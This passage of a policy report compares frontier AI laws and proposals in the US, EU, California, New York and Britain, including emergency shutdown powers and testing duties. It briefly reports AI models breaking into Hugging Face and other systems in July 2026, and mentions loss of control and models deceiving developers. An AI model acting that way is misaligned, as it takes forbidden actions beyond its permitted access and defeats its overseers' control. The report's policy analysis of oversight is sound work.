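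Under that definition, Anthropic's argument about GPT-5.5 would have been central to the June case. If a rival's public model gave the same help, the secretary would have struggled to make the finding. The bill would also have made its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still have claimed to be acting on other national security grounds, but it would have had to explain why.

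The word "foreseeable" in the definition could exclude risks from capabilities that nobody has imagined. Once a tester discovers such a capability, its potential harm may become easy to foresee. The definition therefore suits an emergency order made after a discovery much better than a duty to guard against surprises.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. It would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does, except that a developer would know in advance that it needed permission. The July FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the secretary can justify stopping it, so an inconclusive test would have different consequences under the two bills.

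Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still drafting the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline on 19 November and asked experts for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use could catch a problem like the July 2026 break-ins, which involved models still inside the companies.

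This bill would also give the government some control over how quickly models improve. Commerce's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require a company to limit how much its models' capabilities grow or what inputs go into developing them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Companies could limit inputs without anyone predicting a particular ability, but limiting capability growth would require someone to measure the right abilities.

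The 18-month wait is a serious weakness. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would apply only from July 2028. At AISI's estimated pace of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold during the wait:

$$2^{18/4.7} \approx 14$$

The emergency power would cover part of this gap, but officials would have to use it before most of the testing system existed. The administration has continued to act without a new statute. Its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

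### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, but only once someone has noticed that the threshold missed it.

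Once a model is in the class, its developer must test it, including by attacking it as a malicious user would. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

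A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, developers define in advance how much risk they will accept, and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. They must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities, though this search may not find anything.

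A developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, normally by the time it releases the model. The report is much like a safety case, except that the model can go on sale before the office or any other reviewer has accepted the report. If the Commission later has serious and substantiated concerns, it can test the model itself and require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

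The EU has published thresholds, written duties and a right of appeal, all of which the June directive lacked. The Commission's procedure would probably take longer than the few hours the American government took to remove Fable 5. That is a disadvantage in an emergency, though the American government was faster partly because it did not have to explain its decision.

### California and New York

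*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 is the main American example of such a requirement. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later rounds of training. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to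 $1 million for each violation, but no official can refuse permission to release a model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If criminals used a model's new ability to commit 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, they would steal $2 billion in total, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

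Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If life is in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in may have counted only if it met a separate condition about models deceiving their developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have covered loss of control more generally. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the revised bill adds penalties relating to near misses.

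Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The provision closest to a gate was in the legislature's original bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop that prohibition.

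California may soon go further. On 18 November Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also wants the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The governor-elect has promised to work on this with the legislature from January. Bureau of AI warns that the proposals leave "emergency" undefined and that a shutdown order is useful only if someone has tested how to carry it out.

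Congress may also limit what states can do. The July FRONTIER Act would have prevented them from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover, but as of December none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws. Federal limits on SB 53 would matter outside California too. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

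### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain has some of the most experienced government testers but no law that makes developers submit models to them. The government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release, and publishes some of its findings. It cannot order a company to delay or withdraw a model. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but testing still depends on agreements.

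This has worked better than one might expect. AISI provided much of the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview. Companies may cooperate more readily with testers who cannot punish them, and they benefit from the testers' expertise. But AISI can examine only the versions it receives, which may be weaker than the released model. This was true of the first version of Mythos Preview it received.

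Britain's early access to American models also depends on decisions in Washington, and it became a matter of dispute in September and October 2026. The June order offers the American government access to models before other trusted partners, and a role in choosing those partners. Developers that follow it could therefore give AISI access later than before, or not at all. The directive of 12 June, which made no exception for British or other allied testers, had already shown how abruptly foreign access could end. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

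A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but the company might then release the model elsewhere first. A law would also give Britain little access to models that American companies use only internally. Britain's bargaining position may therefore depend more on whether developers value AISI's work than on whether Parliament makes testing compulsory.

### A capability discovered after release

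Suppose a company releases a model after ordinary testing. Six months later, outside researchers find that a new software tool lets the model take control of power station equipment. Nobody has used this capability in an attack yet, and the company still runs the model on its own servers.

Under current American practice, the Commerce Department could send the company a letter the same day. But the department would first have to learn of the discovery, and the voluntary review cannot ensure that because it takes place before release. The company would be about as unsure as Anthropic was how to get the restriction lifted.

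The July FRONTIER Act would give the company's outside assessor 72 hours to refer the case after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could then issue a temporary order, without giving the company the usual chance to fix the problem first if the danger was too urgent. But a smaller company would have no such assessor, so the secretary would have to learn of the danger some other way. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company might hear of the discovery sooner, and the secretary would also have an emergency power. The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would not help by itself, because this model would already have been approved. Regulators would need the power to suspend an approval, as drug agencies can.

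In the EU, a developer that follows the code must keep monitoring the model after release and update its report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The Commission could test the model and require its withdrawal. If another company had created the dangerous version by modifying the model, that company might not take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally would only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The training that taught Toolformer to use tools took about 0.1% of the original compute.

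California's law would require much less. Nobody has been hurt, so the company might not have to report an incident. It would have to publish a new report only if it released a new or substantially modified model. The attorney general could still seek a penalty if the company broke a promise in its framework to respond to such discoveries. New York's law will work in much the same way. In Britain, AISI could reproduce the attack, warn the company and advise the power stations, but the company would decide whether to change the model.

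If the developer had published the weights, a government could order it to stop distributing them but could not recall the copies, so protection would depend on repairing the power stations' equipment. The June order provides for some of this work through a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches.
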